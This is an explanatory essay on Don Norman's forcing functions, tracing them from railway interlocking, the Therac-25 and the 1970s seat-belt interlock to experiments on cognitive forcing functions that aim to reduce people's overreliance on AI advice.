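# Don Norman's Forcing Functions and Safe Human–AI Interaction

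## What is a forcing function, and where does the idea come from?

A forcing function is a design feature that stops a person from taking the next step until some condition is met. For example, a car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake, and a microwave oven's power cuts out when the door opens. Safety engineers built such devices long before designers had a common name for them. Don Norman, an American cognitive scientist and former Apple executive, popularized the name through his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, which appeared in a revised edition in 2013 as *The Design of Everyday Things*.

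People who build AI systems have since used forcing functions to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. They have also used them to make AI agents, which carry out actions such as running commands, wait for a person before acting. Mechanical forcing functions have a much longer record, with mixed results.

### Norman's definition and the three kinds

Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, treats forcing functions as a form of physical constraint in which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". His first example is a car that won't start unless the driver has a key, or nowadays a card or phone that communicates with the car. A driver could ignore a dashboard notice about needing the key, but can't start the car without it. Norman calls forcing functions the extreme case of strong constraints and grants that many situations do not allow anything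 so strong.

Norman's interest in the subject came from studying accidents. In the preface to the 2002 edition, he recalls joining a group of social and behavioral scientists who studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to find out why the control-room operators had made such terrible mistakes. The group concluded that the design of the control room was at fault, not the operators. If design causes errors, telling people to be careful is a weak way to prevent them. Norman prefers to constrain people's choices until the wrong one is impossible, as with a camera battery that fits only one way round.

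Norman takes three kinds of forcing function from safety engineering. One of them, the interlock, makes operations happen in the proper order. A microwave door is an interlock because nobody can reach inside while the power is on. Another is the brake pedal that has to be pressed before the gear lever will move out of Park. *The “Science” of Human Error*, a patient-safety course from the University of New Mexico, traces the brake-pedal rule to accidents in the 1980s in which Audi cars lurched forward or backward as drivers shifted out of Park. Norman also counts the dead man's switch as an interlock. The operator of a train, lawn mower or chainsaw has to hold down a spring-loaded control, and the machine stops if the operator dies or lets go. The order is less obvious here, but presumably the point is that an operator must be conscious before the machine can run any further.

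A lock-in keeps an operation going so that nobody stops it too early. The standard example is the message that appears when someone quits a program with unsaved work. It is meant to catch people who forget to save, but Norman admits that he now relies on it and routinely quits without saving because he knows the program will offer to save for him. This habit is harmless, but it shows how quickly people learn what a forcing function will do and build habits around it. Norman also describes a commercial version, in which a company keeps customers by making its products incompatible with those of its competitors, so a forcing function need not serve the person it constrains.

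A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous event. Norman's main example is the gate across the stairs at the ground floor of American public buildings. People fleeing a fire tend to run down past the exit and into the basement, where the fire may trap them. The gate stops them at the right floor. The pin in a fire extinguisher is another lockout, because it keeps the extinguisher from going off by accident.

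These categories overlap. The pin also enforces an order (pull, then squeeze), so it could reasonably be called an interlock. Wan and Bolton, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (2021), complain that the literature gives engineers little help in choosing between the kinds. Their rule compares *A*, the set of actions in the correct activity, with *B*, the set of actions in the error. If *B* ⊆ *A*, the correct activity needs every action in the error, so the designer cannot forbid any of them outright and must use an interlock, which controls their order. Shifting out of Park without braking is an example, because the driver has to shift at some point. If *B* contains at least one action outside *A*, a lockout on that action is enough.

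Wan and Bolton rank the interlock as the most restrictive kind of forcing function and the lockout as the least, and they advise using the least restrictive kind that prevents the error. They reason that people sometimes rescue a failing system by doing something its designers never thought of, and each blocked action removes a possible rescue.

The same rule covers forgotten steps, since skipping a step means doing the next one too soon. It doesn't work for the last step of a task, because there is no later step for the designer to block. The designer can instead reorder the task so that the person's main goal comes last. Many cash machines return the card before they dispense the money, and a customer who came for the money seldom leaves either behind.

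### Railway signals and the Therac-25

Railways were the early large-scale example. In a nineteenth-century signal box, some levers moved the points (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another) and others moved the signals. A signalman could mistakenly show a clear signal for a route whose points were set the wrong way, or clear two trains onto crossing paths. British engineers, John Saxby among the first, began connecting the levers mechanically in the 1850s. In a fully interlocked lever frame, a signal's lever could not move until the points were set correctly for that route. Once the signal was clear, the mechanism locked those points and the levers of any conflicting signals. In 1889 Parliament gave the Board of Trade the power to require interlocking on passenger lines. The signalman still decided which train went first. The frame blocked only the combinations that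 engineers already knew to be dangerous, and it worked even when the signalman was tired or hurried.

The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known case of what can happen when a manufacturer removes hardware interlocks. The machine could treat patients with a low-current electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Firing the strong beam without the target in place would give the patient a massive overdose. Earlier models had independent hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the company left much of that protection to software on the Therac-25. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

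In the standard investigation, published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, to a timing fault. An operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software applied only part of the correction, and the strong beam fired with no target in place. The older Therac-20 had a related software fault, but its hardware interlocks cut off the beam and nobody was hurt.

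The company had caused the problem by removing the independent check, which left the program to guard against its own faults. It doesn't follow that software cannot do an interlock's job. The operators were no substitute for that check. The machine often paused with an obscure error message, and staff who saw such pauses every day had learned to press the single key that resumed the treatment.

### The nuisance problem

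Norman warns that forcing functions can be a nuisance in normal use and that many people therefore disable them, which also removes the protection. Some train and machine operators tied down the dead man's switch or put a heavy weight on the pedal. Designers responded with controls that require moderate pressure, repeated pressing and releasing, or replies to queries. These are harder to cheat than a plain pedal, but they detect only what alert operators usually do, not whether the operator is alert.

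Norman thinks designers should reduce the nuisance of a forcing function while keeping its protection. He admires the stair gate as a compromise because it obstructs people enough to make them realize they are leaving the ground floor, but not enough for them to bother propping it open. Anyone who wants to reach the basement can simply open the gate, so much of its protection seems to come from making people notice where they are.

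Norman's warning had a much larger test in American cars in the 1970s. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study requested by Congress, recounts the history. Few Americans then wore seat belts. From January 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as air bags, or a buzzer and light that came on for at least a minute if the driver or front passenger was unbelted. Nearly all manufacturers chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by buckling the belt permanently behind the seat or knotting it so that it could not retract.

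The regulator next required an interlock, exactly as Norman defines it. From August 1973, a new car without automatic protection would not start until the people in front had pulled their belts out by more than four inches or latched them. They also had to sit down before fastening the belt, so they could no longer get around the requirement by leaving it permanently buckled. Three studies from the period measured how many drivers wore belts.

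| Where researchers observed drivers | No reminder | Buzzer and light | Ignition interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule took effect | 23% | 49% and 51% (two versions) | 56% |
| 138 sites in six urban areas | 23% (1972 models) | 25% (1972 models), 28% (1973 models) | 59% (1974 models) |
| 19 cities | not given | about 28% (1973 models) | about 67% (1974 models) |

The street observations are a better guide to ordinary use than the rental figures, because people rarely tamper with a car they have hired. In the rental cars, the buzzer did almost as well as the interlock, and the difference was not statistically significant, but a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. On the street, the buzzer made almost no difference, while belt use was twice as high in cars with the interlock. Buyers of 1974 models may have differed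 a little from buyers of 1973 models, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of thirty percentage points or more.

The Transportation Research Board reports that many motorists eventually disconnected the interlock or found a way round it, and belt use fell back. Some of their irritation was justified. Drivers could not idle the engine or creep along a driveway unbelted, and a parcel on the passenger seat could register as a passenger and keep the car from starting. Later research cited by the Board found that most drivers buckle up after they start the car, some once it is already moving, so the order the interlock required went against habit even for people willing to wear a belt. The regulator had run only one study before it issued the rule, so it had found few of these problems in advance.

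Complaints reached Congress, which ended the requirement in 1974, about a year after it began. The new law barred the regulator from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. A light and chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. In a test with rental cars at the Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second version wore their belts, against 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Because of the backlash, the regulator had lost a strong measure and was left with one that had almost no effect, and that standard was still in force thirty years later.

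The Transportation Research Board concludes from this episode that a device intrusive enough to provoke tampering or political action may end up having no effect, whatever its potential. That is a fair reading, but the episode does not show that interlocks fail in general. Drivers tolerate the brake-pedal interlock on the gear lever, which takes almost no effort and requires only a movement they would make anyway. The seat-belt interlock required something that most drivers at the time did not want to do. State laws later succeeded where it had failed, and observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984, when New York passed the first such law, to 62% in 1992.

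### From blocking actions to prompting thought

Every device described so far acts on what a person does with their hands or feet, so none of them catches errors of judgment. A doctor who settles on the wrong diagnosis may carry out each step of the treatment in the correct order, and no interlock on the equipment will stop the mistake.

Wan and Bolton extend the term to such cases. They call Norman's kinds "hard" forcing functions and add "soft" ones, which communicate a constraint without enforcing it. Some soft ones change the interface, for example with a clearer display or a warning sign. Others change how people think about the task, through training, rules or law. Soft ones don't meet Norman's definition, because a person can ignore them and carry on, but medicine came to use the term for measures like these.

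In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry published *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*. Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them through metacognition, the practice of watching one's own thinking. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that a doctor learns in order to interrupt a predictable error. Croskerry described three levels of strategy: universal, generic and specific, the last aimed at known pitfalls of clinical reasoning. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray might follow a rule to search for a second before putting the image away. Doctors must remember to apply these rules themselves, because nothing blocks the error in the way that a car's interlock keeps it in Park until the driver presses the brake.

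It is uncertain how much this owes to Norman. Croskerry's summary of the proposal credits developments in education theory. People in medicine certainly knew about the older sort of forcing function. The University of New Mexico course teaches them from the 1990 work of James Reason, a British psychologist who had developed the basic classification of human errors with Norman. AHRQ PSNet (2016), the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, mentions forcing functions when recommending Norman's book to clinicians. The two ideas are plainly related, but the shared term doesn't show that one came directly from the other.

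Later medical writers describe the strategy using two modes of thought. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* defines it as deliberately choosing analytic reasoning in situations where intuition may lead to error. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* describes it as interrupting "System 1", the fast, intuitive mode, and engaging "System 2", the slow, deliberate one, for example with a checklist that takes the doctor through alternative diagnoses. Trials of such methods have had mixed results, and one randomized trial, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, did not find enough evidence to recommend its tool.

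Researchers who study AI advice have applied the idea to the design of interfaces rather than to doctors' own thinking. In their work, a cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision to make a person reason rather than go by habit. It is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Accepting a correct suggestion without thinking does not count as overreliance, so experimenters can measure overreliance only in cases where the AI is wrong and the right answer is known. They also need a second measure, because someone who rejects every suggestion shows no overreliance but gets no help from the AI.

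Some of these added steps are interlocks in the original sense. A program can withhold the AI's answer until the user has entered their own, enforcing the order as strictly as a car that requires the driver to press the brake before moving the gear lever. But the program can check only that the user entered something. Detecting whether the user thought about it first is as hard as detecting whether the person pressing a dead man's pedal is awake.

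## Does making people think first reduce overreliance on AI advice?

Many researchers hoped that explanations would prevent overreliance, because people could reject an AI's suggestion when the reasons it gave were bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on 1,626 people, who judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They had help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose on the questions the AI got right and fell on those it got wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

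Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed in *To Trust or to Think* that such results occur because people tend to avoid the effort of checking each explanation. Instead, they form a general view of how competent the AI is and follow it or ignore it on that basis. An explanation can then raise their trust whatever it contains. If this is right, improving the explanations won't help much, because people aren't reading them closely. To make people engage with the explanations, the researchers built cognitive forcing, Croskerry's idea from medicine, into the interface.

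### The meal experiment

The experiment had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavor. They chose the ingredient to replace from one list of about ten options, then its replacement from another list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

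The researchers determined the correct replacement using a database of the flavor molecules in 936 ingredients. For ingredients with sets of molecules *A* and *B*, flavor similarity was |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in either. The best replacement had the highest harmonic mean of flavor similarity and carbohydrate reduction. This average stays low if either number is low, so a substitute with no carbohydrates would still score poorly if its flavor was too different.

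The researchers used a simulated AI, which let them control its mistakes. It was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it always failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. On a plate of salmon, rice and asparagus, for example, such an AI might miss the rice and suggest replacing the asparagus. Anyone who knew a little about food could catch this by looking at the photograph, so forcing people to think had a good chance of working.

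Some participants worked with no AI. Others used one of two explanation-only interfaces, which immediately showed the ingredients the AI had recognized and its top four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestions and explanations but changed when people saw them:

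- **Advice on request:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Own answer first:** participants made the whole decision unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Only two of these designs are forcing functions in Norman's sense. Requiring people to answer first is an interlock, and making them wait is a lockout that ends after a set time, whatever they did in the meantime. Showing advice only on request blocks nothing, since the user can click immediately, and the researchers called it a light form of cognitive forcing. None of the designs involved asking people why the AI might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the study that way.

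Each participant used two interfaces and answered 13 questions with each. The first question was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. The researchers recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who tried, on more than 55% of questions, to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. They excluded another 12 who saw only exploratory designs, whose results the paper does not report. It was reasonable to exclude the 49, who got nothing right, but it means the results describe people who were making some effort, while a real system would also have careless users.

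### Results when the AI was wrong

| | No AI | Explanation-only | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
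| Got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

People without an AI found the right ingredient about half the time. When the AI's advice was wrong, people with an explanation-only interface found it 8% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed at random. Forcing functions raised this to 27%, a statistically significant improvement that reversed a little under half of the drop.

Overreliance on the ingredient choice fell from 64% to 48%, which was also significant. On the full two-part decision, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. The measures differ because some people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient but chose a different replacement for it. This counts as overreliance in the first measure but as the person's own mistake in the second. The ingredient choice seems the better measure because the AI made its mistake there, but the title's claim that forcing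 reduces overreliance depends on using that measure.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that they work equally well, since each AI interface had about 44 blocks of questions on average. The result also doesn't show how they work. In one design, people had to click a button to see the AI's advice. Someone who never clicked it was in effect using the no-AI interface, where people did best on questions the AI got wrong. Part of that design's benefit may come from people not seeing the bad advice.

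Unaided participants found the right ingredient on 49% of these questions. If people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice ended up near the forcing average of 27%, many of them must have found the right ingredient and then given it up when the AI disagreed. Committing to an answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but they may still defer to the AI.

In a statistics blog post, *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica (2022) suggests using the effect of a forcing function as a baseline. That effect estimates how much people's decisions improve when they merely pay attention, so a cleverer explanation or display should have to beat it. In the meal experiment, the baseline is 19 percentage points on the ingredient choice. People in the forcing conditions still scored 22 points lower than people with no AI.

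Some experiments test explanations by asking people to predict the AI's output from them, which makes people read the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this task may itself be a strong forcing function. If so, it will make explanations look more useful than they are to people who are just trying to reach a decision.

### Why overall accuracy did not improve

Forcing did not significantly raise accuracy over all the questions, although the researchers had also predicted that it would. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% of the time with the explanation-only interfaces. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

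Forcing must therefore have lost on correct advice most of what it gained on wrong advice. The paper does not report the loss, but the averages imply it. Let *c* be accuracy when the AI was right. Three quarters of the advice was right, so for the explanation-only interfaces

0.56 = 0.75 × *c* + 0.25 × 0.08,

which gives *c* ≈ 0.72. The same sum for forcing, with 0.57 and 0.27, gives *c* ≈ 0.67. Forcing added 19 points on a quarter of the questions and cost about 5 points on the other three quarters, for a net gain of one point.

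Whether forcing is worthwhile thus depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong advice, *g* the gain in accuracy on wrong advice and *l* the loss on correct advice, then

net gain = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*.

The net gain is zero when *p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*), which is about 0.21 for *g* = 0.19 and *l* = 0.05. By this formula, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and raise it by 4.6 points if the AI is wrong 40% of the time.

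These figures are only illustrative. *l* comes from rounded averages, and rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.25. Sampling error matters more, because the two overall averages have standard errors of about two points each. The true difference could easily be three points higher or lower than observed, which would move the break-even point to about 0.05 or 0.32.

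*g* and *l* might also change with a different AI. For example, people may check an AI less if they see it make few mistakes. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct advice, whether the AI's performance was high or low. An AI that offered analysis without directly recommending an answer reduced both errors, but only when its performance was low.

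Accuracy also depends on which suggestions people reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which people follow an AI exactly as often as it is right. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on whether they reject its correct suggestions or its wrong ones.

Forcing in the meal experiment may have helped people choose better rather than just making them more suspicious. Acceptance of wrong ingredients fell by 16 points. If acceptance of right ones had fallen equally, accuracy on correct advice should have dropped by about 10 points, because unaided people found the right ingredient on roughly 40% of those questions. The inferred drop was only 5 points. But this comparison uses the same rounded averages, so it is only weak evidence.

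The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose following a wrong suggestion does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might in some medical decisions. The break-even point then falls to 0.05, and forcing would be worthwhile even with a fairly accurate AI. But the formula also leaves out time, which counts against forcing. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 13 questions takes six and a half minutes, in a study that lasted 15 minutes on average.

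### Trust and preference

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly correlational. The more people trusted an interface and wanted to use it, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. People who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient on those questions.

The average ratings show much less of a trade-off. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.91 for the explanation-only interfaces and 3.72 for forcing, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but found the task no harder. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the interventions, which is too strong given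 that their willingness to use the forcing designs often averaged 3.62 out of 5.

The correlations could also arise if the design had no effect. Someone who generally trusts AI systems will probably follow more wrong suggestions and report high trust whichever interface they use.

The correlations still give companies reason to be cautious about choosing interfaces by asking users what they like. Participants gave working without an AI the lowest rating, 3.13, although that was when they did best on the questions the AI got wrong. The experiment did not test whether people would put up with forcing for long. American drivers disconnected the seat-belt interlock in their own cars, but the participants could not turn the safeguard off and used it for only a few minutes.

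### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four items from a standard questionnaire, then split the participants at the median score. In the table below, each arrow runs from the explanation-only interfaces to forcing.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
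|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
| Got both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

The paper concludes that the benefit held mostly for people high in need for cognition, because more of their improvements were statistically significant. But it tests the high and low halves separately and doesn't report testing whether the improvement differed between them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes this as a very common error. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is equally large in both, so researchers have to compare the two effects directly.

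The effects look fairly similar in the two halves. Both became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one half and 13 in the other, but with standard errors of five or six points on each average, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The strongest evidence for a real difference is in the full decision, where the improvements were 9 and 3 points. Even there, a rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the averages as independent, suggests that the difference is not significant. Forcing may well help people high in need for cognition more than others, but this experiment does not establish that.

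It is also odd that, with the explanation-only interfaces, people low in need for cognition followed wrong advice less often than the others (50% against 77%) but made more mistakes of their own. This is hard to explain if people who dislike thinking simply let the AI think for them. Perhaps some of them paid little attention to either the photograph or the advice.

The ratings raise the same statistical problem. People high in need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less than the explanation-only ones (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them, while people low in need for cognition showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the second group might therefore accept stricter designs and gain more from them. That is worth trying, but Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) found in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*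 that such people seldom ask for optional advice, so a button for requesting it may suit them badly.

### The limits the researchers state

The researchers say their main limitation is that they tested only one, low-stakes task. They chose nutrition because laypeople can handle it and because judges and doctors are hard to recruit. They have "some confidence" that the results will generalize, since experts also use mental shortcuts for critical decisions. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

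The researchers also expect some users to resist forcing because it makes a system less pleasant to use. They propose using it only for the small fraction of decisions where it is likely to improve the result substantially. To do that, a designer would need models that predict how well a particular person will do on a particular question with and without forcing, and the researchers say these have not yet been built.

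## Does the effect hold for other tasks and for language models?

In the meal experiment, people judged one short suggestion at a time. A language model may produce a plan and several hundred words of text, and the user has to decide whether the whole approach is right. Experiments on such tasks and on medical decisions have given less consistent results than the original study.

### Reviewing an AI's plan

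Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave each of 214 people recruited online five tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the language model GPT-4o had produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans and their drafts. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps.

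Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The assumptions prompt asked them to choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in it. The what-if prompt asked them to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Another group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The prompts are interlocks because people had to respond before they could finish, but any response was acceptable. They also came after people had seen the AI's work, whereas the meal design required people to answer first.

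The researchers counted a response as overreliance when someone's feedback accepted work that contained an error. Overreliance was significantly lower with the assumptions prompt, which had the lowest rate, than with the what-if prompt, which had the highest (*p* = 0.008). The published effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. No forcing group differed significantly from the control group. The abstract says that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the experiment shows only that it led to less overreliance than the what-if prompt, which may have been worse than no forcing at all. The test also treats each person's three judgments as if they came from different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

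A statistical model in the paper's appendix seems to contradict even this result. The model adjusts for the task and for people's thinking styles and experience with AI. Its adjusted accuracy is 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% in the control group and 58% with the what-if prompt, the exact reverse of the order in the raw results. The model also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although they did worse in the raw results. The most likely explanation is that the model counted mistakes as correct answers. If so, adjusted accuracy was really highest with the assumptions prompt, but the adjusted figures are unreliable either way.

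The prompts did not significantly change how users rated their overall workload. People who answered both prompts found them more helpful than people who answered only one did, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the what-if question had interrupted their thinking and another found the assumptions prompt more annoying than helpful.

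### When explanations do help

Sander de Jong and colleagues tried a gentler method in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They showed people only part of the AI's explanation, hoping this would make them engage with it. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with either no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

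People overrelied on wrong suggestions less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full explanations. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. Explanations can therefore reduce overreliance on some tasks, although Bansal and colleagues' experiments seemed to support the claim that they do not prevent it.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had already proposed a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They suggested that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. According to *AI Watchdog*, their five studies, with 731 participants in all, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A full explanation of a route or a spelling correction is probably easy to check against the network or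 the text, but checking an argument for one answer to a law-school logic question may take as long as solving it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing as another way to reduce the effort people save by accepting advice blindly, since they have to do some of the thinking anyway. So a designer who can make an answer easy to check should probably do that before adding a forcing step. The partial-explanation studies cannot show whether forcing would add anything to a full explanation. A partial explanation isn't a forcing function in Norman's sense, because nothing stops the user from accepting the suggestion at once.

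### Writing with a model that invents facts

In an earlier study, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer staff questions about matters such as maternity leave and travel. The company could use such answers to train a model for its human-resources department. For each of eight questions, the employees had a policy document and a suggested reply from a language model. Four of the replies were plausible but had no basis in the document.

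The researchers tried three designs. One required people to write their own answer before they saw the model's reply, and another showed them the document before the rest of the task. The third highlighted the sentences in the document most similar to the reply, without blocking anything. Each person had one design, which was switched on for half of the questions.

Answers scored 4.3 out of 6 for quality when the model's reply was invented and 5.8 when it was sound, and forcing did not significantly narrow that gap. Forcing also had no significant overall effect on quality (*p* = 0.079), although the paper lists better quality among its contributions.

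The study had little chance of detecting a change in overreliance, because people used the invented replies only 13% of the time, compared with 92% for the sound ones. That left about 18 cases of overreliance, spread across three designs that were each sometimes on and sometimes off. The drop in quality is also hard to interpret, because the invented replies were always for the same four questions, which may have been harder.

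Individual answers are more revealing. One participant, who had to answer before seeing the model's reply, wrote that they did not have the information, then replaced this with a version of the model's invented answer. Others copied the invented reply and added the correct information after it, even where the two conflicted. A measure that records only whether someone accepted or rejected the advice cannot describe these mixed answers.

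The burden on users may also carry over to other questions. When the forcing step was switched off, people in the answer-first group used the model's reply 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The researchers suspect that people were making up for their earlier effort. This is plausible, but the direct comparison was not significant (*p* = 0.09) and each group had only about 11 people.

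### The dispute in medicine

Trials with medical students cast doubt on whether prompting people to think reduces errors at all. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught cognitive forcing strategies to senior medical students on an emergency-medicine rotation and compared them with untrained students. On later test cases, the trained students were no better at looking for a second diagnosis after finding the first, or at resisting a diagnosis that came easily to mind. The randomized trial of a cognitive forcing tool for doctors was also discouraging. These results are not conclusive. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on reducing bias, cites an argument that research on teaching clinical reasoning has methodological problems.

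Geoffrey Norman, a Canadian researcher in medical education whose work is unconnected with Don Norman's, has a more basic objection. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), he and several colleagues argued that many diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge rather than hasty thinking, and that slow reasoning produces errors too. Pausing will not help a doctor who has never learned to recognize a disease. In an earlier trial, his group told some trainee doctors to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups diagnosed about 45% of the cases correctly.

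One reply is that a step built into a decision differs from training, because Sherbino's students had to remember the strategy and notice when a case called for it, while a program can enforce the step every time. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives another reason to think the order matters. People who see the AI's advice first may dwell on that one possibility and never think of the alternatives.

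This reply is compatible with Geoffrey Norman's objection. A forcing step cannot supply knowledge, but it might help people use what they already know instead of deferring to the AI. If so, it should work best when people could have found the answer without help. The meal experiment fits this, because people working without the AI found the right ingredient on about half of the questions where the AI was wrong.

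A mammogram study shows how far expertise protects people when there is no forcing step. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
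|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Knowledge helped, as Geoffrey Norman would expect, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestions.

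Other studies tested whether forcing helps in medical decisions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The step made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, and they took no longer over the task. *AI Watchdog* reports that the failed experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence had 373 participants, and that forcing did worst among people low in need for cognition. This counts against the idea that such people might gain more from stricter designs. Violence is hard to predict, so perhaps participants knew too little for a forcing step to help.

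In emergencies, people may form their own judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation, even when nothing forces them to. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for time-critical medical decisions using written cases. Participants often made an initial decision while the patient's details were still coming in, so a recommendation that appeared at the end worked rather like a cognitive forcing function. Participants who received both an AI summary of the patient's information and a recommendation did not make significantly different decisions from those who received only the summary.

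The reply to Geoffrey Norman therefore succeeds only in part. Building the step into the program ensures that people go through it, but these studies give little evidence that it helps professionals catch wrong advice. None of them followed professionals through weeks of ordinary work. One researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM thinks professionals in high-stakes fields may be more willing to tolerate the extra effort than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems. But *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing can make people defer to automated advice even more, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

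### Is it more than extra effort?

Even a successful forcing experiment may not reveal much. Jessica Hullman, the computer scientist who suggested using the effect of forcing as a baseline, finds such results a little disappointing because they seem to show that interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions. If so, people were probably not thinking much beforehand. Hullman expects the harder problems to be those where people do think carefully but start from a mistaken belief, which a pause does not correct.

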